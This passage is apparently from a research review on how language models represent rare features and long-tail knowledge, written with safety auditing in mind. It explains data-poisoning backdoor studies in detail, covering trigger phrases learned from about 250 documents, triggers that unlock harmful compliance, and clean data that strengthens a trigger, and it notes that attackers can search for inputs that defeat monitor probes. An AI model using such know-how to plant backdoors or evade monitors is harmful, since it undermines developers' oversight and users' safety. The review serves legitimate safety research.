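Liu and colleagues conclude that language models are in the strong superposition regime. They examined four families of open models (GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Qwen2.5) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature, represented by its row in the model's last matrix, which turns the final activations into scores for the next token. No row had a length of zero, although each vocabulary was far larger than the model's width, *m*. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/*m*. The part of the loss that depends on width fell as *m*^−0.91, close to the toy model's 1/*m*. Token frequencies followed a power law with α near 1, so under weak superposition extra width should have helped very little.

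This is better evidence about tokens than about concepts. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries, and *m*²/2 is about 131,000 even at a width of 512, so every token could belong to the strongly represented group. There may be millions or billions of concepts. A row of normal length also doesn't prove that the model can recognise or use a rare token. As Liu and colleagues point out, the training loss penalises probability given to wrong tokens, so a rare token may need a vector just to keep its score down. Random directions would also produce overlaps that fall as 1/*m*. Wider models usually have more layers, so the exponent of 0.91 doesn't isolate the effect of width.

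### The width at which every feature fits

Guo and colleagues trained the toy model without weight decay, so nothing in the training rule pushed it towards either dropping some features or representing them all. They still found both outcomes, depending on the network's width. In narrow networks, some features had vectors of normal length and the rest had vectors of almost zero length. This happened even when all features were equally frequent, so a shortage of dimensions can remove features that are no rarer than the rest. As the width grew, the network kept more features until it represented all of them, which the team calls a transition from partial to full representation.

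The transition comes where keeping a feature becomes cheaper than dropping it. If Ē features are active on an average input, each reading picks up noise from about Ē others, and the variance of that noise is proportional to Ē/*m*. Dropping a feature costs the same at any width. Setting the two costs against each other gives a critical width of

*m** ~ Ē log(*n*/Ē)

For *n* = 10,000 and Ē = 50, with strengths between 0 and 2, the constant in front is 1 and the formula gives a width of about 265. The formula is exact only for very large networks. In the experiments with these values, the team treats networks of width 350 or more as fully representing their features.

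Nobody knows *n* or Ē for a language model, but we can try rough values. If 100 out of a billion concepts are active at a time, the formula gives a width of about 1,600. If 300 are active, it gives about 4,500, slightly more than the width of Gaperon-8B. The number of active concepts matters far more than the total because the width grows only logarithmically with the total.

Unequal frequencies raise the critical width, and the network then adds features in order of frequency, with the rarest last. Rarity made no difference to the choice in the table of opposite pairs, but it matters in a crowded network because of false alarms. Every input adds noise to the readings of absent features, and a rare feature is absent almost all the time. It therefore needs a more negative bias, which removes more of the signal when the feature does appear. Applied to single features, Guo and colleagues' equation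 for the best bias gives about 2.4 standard deviations of the noise for a feature active on one input in 200, and about 4.4 for one active on one input in a million. Relative to the loss from dropping the feature, the loss from keeping it is then a little more than twice as large for the rarer one. A 5,000-fold difference in frequency thus changes the trade-off surprisingly little, though enough to determine the order in which the network adds features.

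The clean split between kept and dropped features disappears when frequencies fall off steeply. With exponents well above 1, the lengths of the vectors shrink gradually with rank.

### How much rare features overlap

Among the features a network keeps, rarer ones get smaller shares of the dimensions, so they overlap more with other features and have noisier readings. Guo and colleagues measure each feature's share with a score *h* between 0 and 1, and the scores of all the features add up to the number of dimensions, *m*. Once all vectors are scaled to length 1, a feature's squared overlaps with the others add up to about 1/*h*. In a network with 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions, the average share is 0.1, and a feature with that share has a total squared overlap of about 10. A feature with half that share has a total of about 20.

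Both papers therefore find that rare features overlap more, but their results differ on which features have longer vectors. Liu and colleagues found that frequent features did, whereas Guo and colleagues found that rare features did, provided that the network kept them at all. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the noise, since a rare feature needs a more negative bias and a longer vector makes up for the signal that the bias removes. The experiments differed in several ways that might account for the conflicting results. For example, Liu and colleagues used reversed weight decay, which pulled every vector towards the same length, while Guo and colleagues used none and studied milder differences in frequency.

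The disagreement matters for explaining why a sparse autoencoder's dictionary might miss rare features. If rare features have long vectors, vector length can't be the reason, and the only remaining reason is that the features have few examples.

### What a network can store and what a probe can read

A toy model shows the arrangement of features that training produces, but other arrangements might keep more features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves limits that apply to any arrangement. It separates two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activations are a sum of feature vectors, and linear accessibility means that a linear probe can also read each feature back out.

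Suppose that at most *k* of *n* features are active at once. The table ignores constant factors, so only the comparisons between rows are meaningful:

| How features are read | Dimensions | *k* = 100, *n* = 1 million | *k* = 100, *n* = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any method, enough | *k* log(*n*/*k*) | 920 | 1,600 |
| Linear probes, at least | (*k*²/log *k*) log(*n*/*k*) | 20,000 | 35,000 |
| Linear probes, enough | *k*² log *n* | 138,000 | 207,000 |

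The first row is an older result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. The other two are new. Adding a bias and a ReLU after the probe improves on the second row by at most a constant factor.

These results count against the idea that a network must lose rare concepts for lack of dimensions. Storing a thousand times more features takes less than twice as many dimensions, whichever way one reads the features. A rare concept also adds almost nothing to the number of features active at once. But the gap between the first row and the others means a network could store a feature that no linear probe can read reliably.

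Guo and colleagues' networks read each feature with one linear step, a bias and a ReLU, yet their critical width grows with the number of active features, not its square. The two results are compatible because Garg and colleagues require every feature to be read correctly for every possible combination of *k* active features. In the worst combination, all the interference has the same sign and totals about *k*/√*m*, while on a typical input the signs are mixed and the total is only about √*k*/√*m*. Guo and colleagues measure average error, so they can ignore the bad combinations if these are rare enough. A safety monitor may not be able to ignore them, because an attacker can search for an input on which the monitor's probe fails.

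### Correlated features

So far the features have been independent. Real concepts tend to appear together, and overlap between them can then improve the readings. To see how much this matters, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the toy model on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage.

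The word "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members appeared too rarely to get nearly independent directions. The network's reconstructions still explained more than half of the variance in whether each word was present in real passages, but almost none when the input contained that word alone. Each word's own signal was too weak, and interference from related words supplied the rest of the signal. In 81% of the passages that mentioned the Beatles, the network reconstructed the word better than from the word alone. In similar passages that didn't mention the band, the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed most false alarms.

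Tight compression and weight decay both encourage a network to exploit correlations between features. If the network instead keeps *n* features by filtering out interference, the squared lengths of their vectors add up to about *n*. Exploiting correlations can reduce that total to about *m*, the number of dimensions. Words that occur together then point in similar directions. In one network, "December" raised the reading for "Christmas", and the months formed a circle in calendar order. A linear decoder could still recover the months almost perfectly, although no two of their directions were at right angles.

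The network recovered rare words less well overall. With 800 dimensions, a linear decoder recovered at least half of the variance, the team's standard, for the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words met that standard only with a non-linear decoder. The paper puts the remaining 5,400 or so in neither group, which suggests that the network recovered most of them poorly.

Correlation can both help and hurt the representation of a rare safety-critical concept. A dangerous laboratory technique usually appears among other words about chemistry, which could help the network represent it. But the reading then depends partly on those words, so it may be weak when the technique appears in a poem and too high when the text is about harmless chemistry. A trigger phrase that an attacker scatters through unrelated documents has no regular context, so its own signal has to be strong enough.

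### When overlap becomes merging

Two features can share a dimension without merging, for example when they point in opposite directions and are never active together. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) give marine biology and abstract algebra as an example of concepts that could share dimensions because they almost never appear in the same text. They contrast this with concepts such as the days of the week, which may share dimensions because their order matters. That overlap holds information about how the concepts are related, rather than only saving space.

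If two features have merged fully, so that their vectors point in exactly the same direction, they can't be separated using that direction alone, even if they are never active together. Other active features may still distinguish them. If "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" had the same direction, for example, a later layer could use a feature for fish to separate them.

Garg and colleagues prove that a network can give all its features nearly parallel vectors and still allow linear probes to read each one. A feature's probe has to be nearly at right angles to the other features' vectors, but it doesn't have to point along the feature's own vector. Take two vectors of length 1 in a plane, A = (1, 0) and B = (0.9, 0.44), whose overlap is 0.9. The probe (1, −2.06) gives 1 for A and 0 for B. However, this probe has a length of about 2.3, so it magnifies any noise along its direction by that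 factor. At an overlap of 0.99 the factor is about 7, and at 0.999 it is about 22. Features therefore merge gradually as their overlap increases, and the point at which two become indistinguishable in practice depends on how much noise the rest of the network adds.

The toy model cannot use such probes because it reads each feature with the same vector that stores it. Two features with an overlap of 0.99 would therefore look almost identical in its output, even though its activations still distinguish them. Liu and colleagues' crowded rare features may have this problem. Real networks store and read features with different weights, so they are freer to separate such features if doing so lowers the training loss.

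In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether overlap predicts mistakes in Llama-3.2-3B, an open language model. They used two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, and kept only those for which the model could answer each step separately. They then estimated a vector for each step from its own question and measured the overlap between the two. The model made more mistakes on the combined question when the overlap was larger, and the correlation between overlap and accuracy was −0.855 when questions were grouped by overlap. The same kind of measure also predicted which facts the model would fail to recall in languages other than English.

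Lu and colleagues trained smaller networks on artificial commands and found that the directions for different concepts were more separate when training covered more combinations of those concepts. This gives some reason to expect overlap among concepts that a network has seen in few settings. But the studies did not vary how rare a concept was. The results for Llama are also correlations, so two steps with similar vectors might be hard to combine for some other reason.

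Lu and colleagues' results suggest that overlap is most harmful between concepts that a model needs at the same time. For a backdoor trigger, these include the language, topic and format of the prompt. Some of them are active on a large share of inputs, which makes them especially harmful to overlap with, in the sense of the table's last row. Training should therefore separate the trigger's direction more strongly from theirs than from the direction of another rare phrase that never appears with it.

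## How well do trained models learn the long tail of their data?

The theory so far predicts that a crowded network will recall rare items less well, and may drop some or pack them close together. Trained language models do recall rare facts less well than common ones. Showing that crowding is the reason is much harder, because a model that has seen a fact only a few times might fail to learn it even with plenty of room.

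### Facts that few documents mention

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For a question about where Dante was born, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about 10 such documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

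People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't inherently harder. The team also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that originally had many documents, so the documents themselves seem to improve accuracy. The document counts are rough, because only a third of a sample of 300 documents held enough information to answer the question.

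Kandpal and colleagues also extrapolated from BLOOM models of different sizes and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 documents. A single model family from 2022 is a poor basis for such a forecast, and models have improved much since. Still, Shah and Kathrotia's 2026 survey of the field, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, concludes that failures on rare knowledge have persisted as models have grown.

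### Recall by model size and topic

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (May 2026) combined model size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 language models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from energy, with 8.6 million published works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated service looked up the models' 8,913 references and scored their titles, authors and other details. A language model then scored whether each reference was on topic. The two scores were multiplied to give each reference a quality between 0 and 1.

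The formula comes from the 16 dense models, which use all their parameters on every token and range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions. *S* is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly publications, and stands in for the topic's frequency in the training data. The sigmoid σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The formula gives these scores:

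| Works on the topic | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 32 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A model must be about twice as large to get the same score on a topic with a tenth as many works. Model size alone explains 42% of the variance across the 384 model-topic pairs, and size and topic frequency together explain 60%. Within single model families, they explain 74–94%, though two of the four families have only three models each. Quality also rose with the number of works for 37 of the 38 models in the full set.

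Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The references that Llama 3.1 got right had a median of 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter model and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter model. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters gave nine references for political science, and eight were Robert Dahl's famous book *Polyarchy*, listed with different years.

These results are good evidence that recall gets worse with rarity across many kinds of model, and that larger models partly make up for this. The grading looks sound. Smith co-founded the grading service, but the other four authors checked it against human raters and found that it never accepted a fabricated reference as real. However, the study is correlational, and its error estimates treat the 384 pairs as independent even though each model and each topic appears in many of them.

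### Interference or a limited budget?

Smith and colleagues use superposition to motivate their formula. In their account, a concept's signal grows with its frequency, and a larger model has a lower noise floor. This is essentially the condition for recall in a matrix memory.

The assumption about signals has some independent support. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, a 2025 paper, cites earlier work in which entities that appeared more often in pretraining tended to produce longer activation vectors. That agrees with Liu and colleagues' toy networks, in which frequent features had longer vectors, but not with Guo and colleagues' result.

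But the formula would be the same under many other accounts. Smith and colleagues chose the sigmoid because it is convenient and stays between 0 and 1, and the fitted coefficients absorb all the exponents that the theory would predict. They did not measure the overlap between vectors, and they acknowledge that the data are consistent with the superposition account but do not distinguish it from the alternatives.

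The task is also harder when a topic has fewer works. A model asked for ten references on energy can list the ten most famous of 8.6 million works, but ten references on school dropout prevention in rural areas make up almost a third of the catalogue's works on that topic. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest open model in the study, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on the rural topic, but some of that gap may come from the shortage of possible answers.

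In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that does not require overlap. They treat a model as having a fixed capacity, measured in bits. A bit used to store a fact lowers the average loss in proportion to the fact's frequency, while a bit used for general web text lowers it by an amount that shrinks as the model grows, because larger models have already learned the most useful patterns. The allocation that minimizes loss therefore leaves out any fact below a certain frequency, and this threshold falls as the model grows.

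In one experiment, researchers trained small language models on web text mixed with biographies of invented people. When biographies of 1.28 million people made up 30% of the mixture, models with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing about them. At 40%, the models answered about 80% of questions correctly. At 20%, longer training did not help, even though each biography then appeared at least about 200 times.

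Deleting the biographies of a random half of the people raised accuracy from near zero to 37%. The team kept biographies at 20% of the training data, so each remaining biography appeared twice as often. When the team kept 62.5% of the people, accuracy stayed near zero. A model can therefore be trained on a fact hundreds of times without learning it if using the same capacity for the rest of the data lowers the training loss more.

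In a further experiment with models of 70 million to 410 million parameters, the threshold frequency was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.15. At that rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. Smith and colleagues' formula, however, implies that a model ten times larger can cope with a topic that has about 1,650 times fewer works. Both could be right if the frequency of individual facts grows roughly as the cube root of the number of works on a topic. This is plausible because new papers mostly add new facts instead of repeating old ones. If so, the number of works on a topic is a poor guide to how rare its facts are.

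The budget explanation doesn't rule out interference, since the best crowded associative memory also leaves out items past a cut-off. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to hold a rare fact's frequency and the model's size fixed while changing what else the model stores nearby.

### When a common fact suppresses a rare one

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) came close to such a test. The team built pairs of statement sets that shared most of their words but had different answers, and made one set in each pair more common. Models often gave the common answer to the rare prompt, an error the team calls knowledge overshadowing. In one example, a model asked to name a famous singer in North Korea answers Kim Jong Un.

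The team trained models from scratch on artificial data containing two sets, one between 2 and 100 times as common as the other. They measured how often a rare prompt produced the common answer, relative to how often a common prompt did. This relative rate rose linearly with the logarithm of the frequency ratio, and it also rose when the shared words made up more of the prompt. Interference would explain both results, since prompts that share more words probably have more similar vectors, and interference is worst when a strong concept has a similar vector.

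Overshadowed facts can still be in the model. Zhang and colleagues recovered many of them by comparing the model's predictions with and without the neglected word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives Kim Jong Un a probability of 0.5 and a real singer 0.1. Without the word "singer", the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.01. Including the word makes the real singer ten times more likely and Kim less likely, so a method based on that change picks the singer. Without retraining, this method raised Llama-2-7b-chat's accuracy on the team's synthetic test from 21% to 47%. In the corrected cases, the model had stored the rare fact, but too weakly to give it as the answer.

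Zhang and colleagues found more overshadowing in larger models. This may not contradict Smith and colleagues, because the two groups measured different things. Zhang and colleagues trained models on small artificial datasets and counted one kind of mistake, while Smith and colleagues tested how well finished models recall real references. Larger models could recall more facts overall and still confuse a higher proportion of closely matched pairs. To judge whether a larger model keeps more of the tail, I put more weight on the tests of finished models, and Gu and colleagues' controlled experiments agree with them.

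Fame alone does not explain these mistakes either. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports a test on questions about scientists. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, and in every setting the models made fewer errors on those questions than on the others. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports that about 40–70% of wrong answers named something more popular than the right answer, but this could happen without any bias towards popular answers if most of the alternatives were popular. A rare fact seems to be at risk mainly when the prompt itself strongly suggests a more common answer.

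### Rare classes that merge

An overshadowed fact still has its own answer, even if the model seldom gives it. In a classifier, rare classes can lose even the vectors that distinguish them from one another. Fang, He and colleagues (2021) call this minority collapse in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*.

The last layer of a classifier has one vector per class, and the score for a class is the dot product of its vector with the input's activations. Fang and colleagues keep this layer and replace everything below it with the assumption that each training example can have any activations, subject to a limit on their average squared length. The class vectors have a similar limit. The two limits play the role of weight decay, and the model minimises cross-entropy within them. With ten equally common classes, the best solution spreads the class vectors as far apart as possible,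 at about 96 degrees to one another.

Suppose some classes have *R* times as many examples as the others. As *R* grows, the vectors for the rare classes move closer together, and above a threshold they become identical. For any input, the network then gives all the rare classes equal probability.

Merging the three rare classes adds very little to the average loss. With seven common classes, three rare ones and *R* = 1,000, the rare classes make up about 0.04% of the data. A network that recognises an example as rare but can't tell which of the three classes it belongs to has a loss of ln 3, or about 1.1, on that example. Averaged over the whole dataset, this is only about 0.0005. Separating the three vectors would use up length that lowers the average loss more when it is used for the common classes.

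The threshold depends on the numbers of common and rare classes and on the length limits, and stronger weight decay lowers it. Fang and colleagues proved that the vectors merge as *R* goes to infinity. Their evidence for a finite threshold comes from solving the simplified model numerically and from training image classifiers on two standard datasets with ten classes each. In VGG networks, the vectors began to merge close to where the simplified model predicted. In a ResNet with seven common classes, they merged completely at *R* = 3,000 on one dataset and 5,000 on the other. At those values, each rare class had only one or two training images.

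The simplest remedy is to show the network each rare example several times, which has much the same effect as giving it more weight in the loss. In the simplified model, repeating each rare example *w* times is equivalent to having *w* times as many of them. In the real networks it moved the rare vectors apart again and improved accuracy on new images. These are the results for the rare classes of FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, at *R* = 1,000:

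| Network | Common classes | Accuracy without repetition | Best accuracy with repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 3 | 15% | 41% |
| VGG11 | 5 | 20% | 57% |
| VGG11 | 7 | 17% | 31% |
| ResNet18 | 3 | 31% | 38% |
| ResNet18 | 5 | 34% | 53% |
| ResNet18 | 7 | 6% | 8% |

Repeating the rare examples 1,000 times, enough to fully balance the classes, never gave the best accuracy. A network that sees the same six images thousands of times probably learns those images better than it learns the class.

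Unlike the merging in the toy models, minority collapse does not require crowding. The proof assumes at least as many dimensions as classes, and the image networks have many more. Rare classes merge because weight decay penalizes separate vectors, and the rare examples contribute too little to the loss to outweigh that penalty. Making the network wider would therefore not obviously help.

It is unclear whether language models do the same. Predicting the next token is a classification problem with tens of thousands of classes, and under Zipf's law the most common token is 100,000 times as frequent as the one at rank 100,000. Language models also usually train with weight decay. But Fang and colleagues trained their classifiers for 350 passes through the data, until the common classes had almost no loss left. A language model trains on most of its text only once or a few times, and its loss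 stays well above zero because text is never fully predictable. Training may therefore end long before the vectors for rare tokens settle into the arrangement the theory describes.

Liu and colleagues measured low average overlap between token vectors in open language models, which is evidence against large-scale merging. But a small merged group could easily go unnoticed in an average. If 100 tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 had identical vectors, they would raise the average squared overlap by only 0.000004, compared with a normal level of about 0.00024 at a width of 4,096.

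Even if rare tokens did merge, this might not affect a backdoor. The Gaperon trigger makes the model produce ordinary French words, which are common outputs. The model has to recognise the trigger pattern in its earlier layers, but the trigger has no output class of its own. Minority collapse is a more direct concern for rare outputs, such as the name of an obscure toxin.

### Why networks memorise single examples

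Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a network with enough capacity should memorise examples it has seen only once. This contrasts with the discussion so far, in which networks seemed to sacrifice performance on the tail to do better elsewhere.

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many subgroups, such as birds of different species in different settings, whose frequencies have a long tail. Suppose a learner can't label examples from a subgroup correctly until it has seen one. Some subgroups will appear exactly once in the training data. A few of these are outliers that will never matter again, but others are moderately rare and will come up in future. The learner can't tell which is which from a single example, so it does best by memorising both.

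If 50,000 examples are drawn from 50,000 subgroups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, about 17% of the examples will be the only one from their subgroup. A subgroup that appears once has an expected frequency of about 0.47 in 50,000, five times that of the rarest subgroup. Ignoring all these single examples would add 7 or 8 percentage points to the error rate.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured memorisation in image classifiers. They define memorisation of an example as the increase in the probability that a network labels it correctly when the example is included in the training data. Measuring this directly would take millions of training runs, so they estimated it by training 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each image, they then compared the networks trained with it to those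 trained without it.

About 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered accuracy on new images by 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by 2.6. The team also found 1,298 test images that each depended heavily on one training image, usually one that looked very similar. These networks had therefore learned something from a single example that they could apply to a new case.

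To save compute, Feldman and Zhang also tried training the full network once and then retraining only its last layer on the random subsets. This failed completely to detect memorised images, probably because the lower layers had already learned to separate those images, so leaving them out of the last layer's training made no difference. The result is encouraging for someone looking for rare concepts because it suggests that the activations carry information about individual rare examples, though it does not show that each example has its own direction.

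Feldman's argument and the budget explanation are compatible. Storing a rare item lowers the average error when a model has spare capacity, but displaces something more useful when it doesn't. Image classifiers have plenty of capacity for their datasets and see every image many times, whereas Gu and colleagues' language models were too small for the text they were learning. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument, suggesting that memorising rare items can also help a network handle new combinations of them.

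### What compression removes

Feldman predicts that if a network stores rare items in its spare capacity, it should lose them first when it is made smaller. Earlier experiments with image classifiers supported this. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues found that removing a large share of a network's weights barely changed its average accuracy but lowered accuracy much more on a small set of images, many of them unusual.

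Distillation is another way to make a smaller model. It trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, argue that a narrow student has to drop the teacher's least important features. They estimate that each dimension can hold 1/(*a* ln(1/*a*)) features if each feature is active a fraction *a* of the time. This implies the same formula for the width needed to fit every feature that Guo and colleagues found in toy networks.

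Sarkar and Deka used Pythia-410M, a small open language model with a width of 1,024, as the teacher. A sparse autoencoder on its middle layer gave about 28,700 features, each active about 0.8% of the time on average. At that rate, each dimension could hold about 27 features, so a student with a width of 128 would have room for 3,446 and lose the other 88%. Sarkar and Deka trained students of five widths, and the narrower ones imitated the teacher less well. The decline roughly matched the formula's prediction once the researchers had fitted a scale and a constant.

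Sarkar and Deka then trained linear probes for six concepts, such as whether a text is French, legal or about sports. The probes worked almost as well on the narrowest student as on the teacher, with an average change of 1.3 percentage points. They explain that hundreds of features support each of these broad concepts, so enough survive.

The 88% is a prediction, however, and the team did not check which features had disappeared. They also counted only features that were active on more than one token in 100,000, which would exclude a trigger as rare as Gaperon's, at about one token in four million. A student of any width might also miss such a trigger because it has too few examples to learn the teacher's response. These students trained on about 490 million tokens, of which only about 120 would belong to a concept that rare.

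The six probes are therefore not evidence that distillation preserves rare safety-critical concepts. Testing this would require a teacher with a known rare concept and students of several widths, only some of which saw the concept often during distillation.

### Facts, classes and abstract concepts

These studies use items that are easy to count and to mark as right or wrong, such as trivia answers, paper titles and image classes. Some safety-critical concepts are similar. A step in making a toxin is a fact, and Kandpal and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that models recall it less well when few documents mention it. A backdoor trigger resembles a stored pair, although the attacker chooses how many poisoned documents to plant.

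Deception turns up in novels, court reports and advice columns, often without the word itself, so we have no obvious way to count its occurrences and no reason to assume that it is rare. A model can also learn about it from related concepts such as lying, bluffing and fraud. It might still represent a narrower concept poorly, such as an AI system deceiving its own developers. We can't use Smith and colleagues' formula to find out, because it predicts how well a model recalls references on a topic, and a model could recognise a lie without knowing any papers about deception.

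Even with plain facts, models can recognize and use information that they can't recall. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer, accuracy rose sharply, especially on rare questions, and was higher for rare questions than for common ones. Similarly, a model that can't recite a dangerous procedure may still be able to follow one that a user pastes into the prompt.

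## Are safety-critical concepts rare, and do models learn them when they are?

The concepts that auditors look for range from very common to extremely rare. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) searched a web corpus for discussion of AI, including fictional machines such as HAL 9000, and flagged 9.30% of the data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that 8.42% of web documents contained two or more terms from a list related to biological threats. Both searches also catch plenty of harmless text, so AI misbehaviour and dangerous biology must be rarer than these figures suggest. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied a much rarer case, a planted trigger that appeared about once per billion tokens.

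| Concept | Frequency in training data |
|---|---|
| AI systems, real or fictional | up to 9.3% of the data |
| Biology related to threats | up to 8.4% of documents |
| Gaperon's French trigger | about one token in 4 million |
| Souly and colleagues' rarest working trigger | about one occurrence per billion tokens |

Deception in general is probably common in training data, so the risk is that a model merges a narrower concept, such as an AI system deceiving its developers, with lying in general. The details of a dangerous procedure appear rarely, so a model may learn them weakly or not at all. In experiments, models learn backdoor triggers easily, even though frequency alone would suggest that triggers are the most likely of the three to go unlearned.

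### A backdoor from 250 documents

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget well, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each contained 100, 250 or 500 scattered poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

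To measure the attack's success, the team had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A value of 50 means that each token is about as hard to guess as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. The team counted a rise of more than 50 as a working backdoor. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in every size of model by the end of training, but with 100, the attack failed.

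The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model with the standard amount of data, and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The backdoor worked about equally well in both, although the share was about 20 times smaller for the larger model. With 500 poisoned documents, the backdoor also appeared at about the same stage of training in every model, after training on the same number of them.

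The larger models in this experiment had more data, so they could have made up for the dilution by learning better. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* gives this idea some support, reporting that larger models learned harmful behaviour from less exposure in fine-tuning experiments on 24 models. But Souly and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned examples while keeping the model the same. They resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an open model, with 0.1% to 5% of the examples poisoned to make it switch from English to German. The success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

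The backdoored models also behaved normally when a prompt contained a phrase that only looked like the trigger. Judging by their behaviour, they had not merged the trigger with similar phrases. We can't infer from this whether a sparse autoencoder would have a latent for the trigger.

### Why the number of examples matters more than their share

In the associative memories described earlier, an item's strength equals its frequency only after a single step on a very large batch. Ordinary training takes many steps, and the size of each update depends on the model's error. With cross-entropy, an example raises the score of the correct next token in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose a trigger should produce a German word to which the model gives a probability of 0.001. The first example raises the word's score by almost the largest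 possible amount. Once *p* reaches 0.95, another example raises it by only about a twentieth as much.

Clean text doesn't contain the trigger, and most of it is already fairly predictable to a trained model. Training on it can therefore weaken the backdoor only indirectly, for example by changing weights that the trigger shares with other inputs.

Dilution may matter little when a memory has spare capacity, according to Cabannes and colleagues' approximation. With step size 1 and five outputs, as before, a pair that appears 250 times reaches a strength of about 7.1. A common pair reaches 15.4 after a million appearances and 18.4 after 20 million. Adding 20 times more clean data therefore raises the ratio of the common pair's strength to the rare pair's from 2.2 to 2.6. If strength were proportional to frequency, this ratio would grow 20-fold.

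Souly and colleagues also found that models needed more poisoned examples when many were in the same batch. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned examples. This fits the account above, because the examples in one batch all correct the same initial error.

A concept's low share of the training data is therefore weak evidence that a model stores it weakly, but there still seems to be a minimum number of examples needed to learn it. The 100 documents that were too few in these experiments are in the same range as the number of examples behind Apertus's unreliable German trigger. A learned trigger can also weaken with further training. When Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia on clean data alone, the backdoor's success rate slowly fell, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned documents. They tried too few mixtures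 to explain this pattern, and they didn't test whether the backdoors survive realistic safety training.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Adding clean data can even help a model learn a trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed one copy of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to answer only in German. They had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael and kept only the answers that contained nothing but numbers. A second copy trained on 5,000 of these lists still answered every ordinary question in English. When the team added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the second copy answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

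The team found similar results with old-fashioned bird names that led a model to speak like someone from the 19th century, and with a small image classifier that learned to read digits with a white patch as a 7:

| Behaviour | Poisoned examples | Clean examples added | Rate without clean data | Rate with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
| 19th-century persona | 600 | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
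| Reads patched digits as 7 | 500 | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Longer training doesn't explain the German result. Training on the poison alone for the same number of steps produced no German answers, and using 20 times as much poison produced at most 4% German answers.

Clarke and colleagues propose that the model initially can't separate the effect of the name Michael from that of the number task, because the two always appear together in the poisoned data. The task affects much more of the text than the name does, so linking the German habit to the task takes a smaller change to the model. That link has no effect on ordinary questions, which don't involve number lists. The clean examples show the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the better explanation.

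Their regression model makes this precise. The fraction of the behaviour that the trigger produces on ordinary prompts is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*_c))

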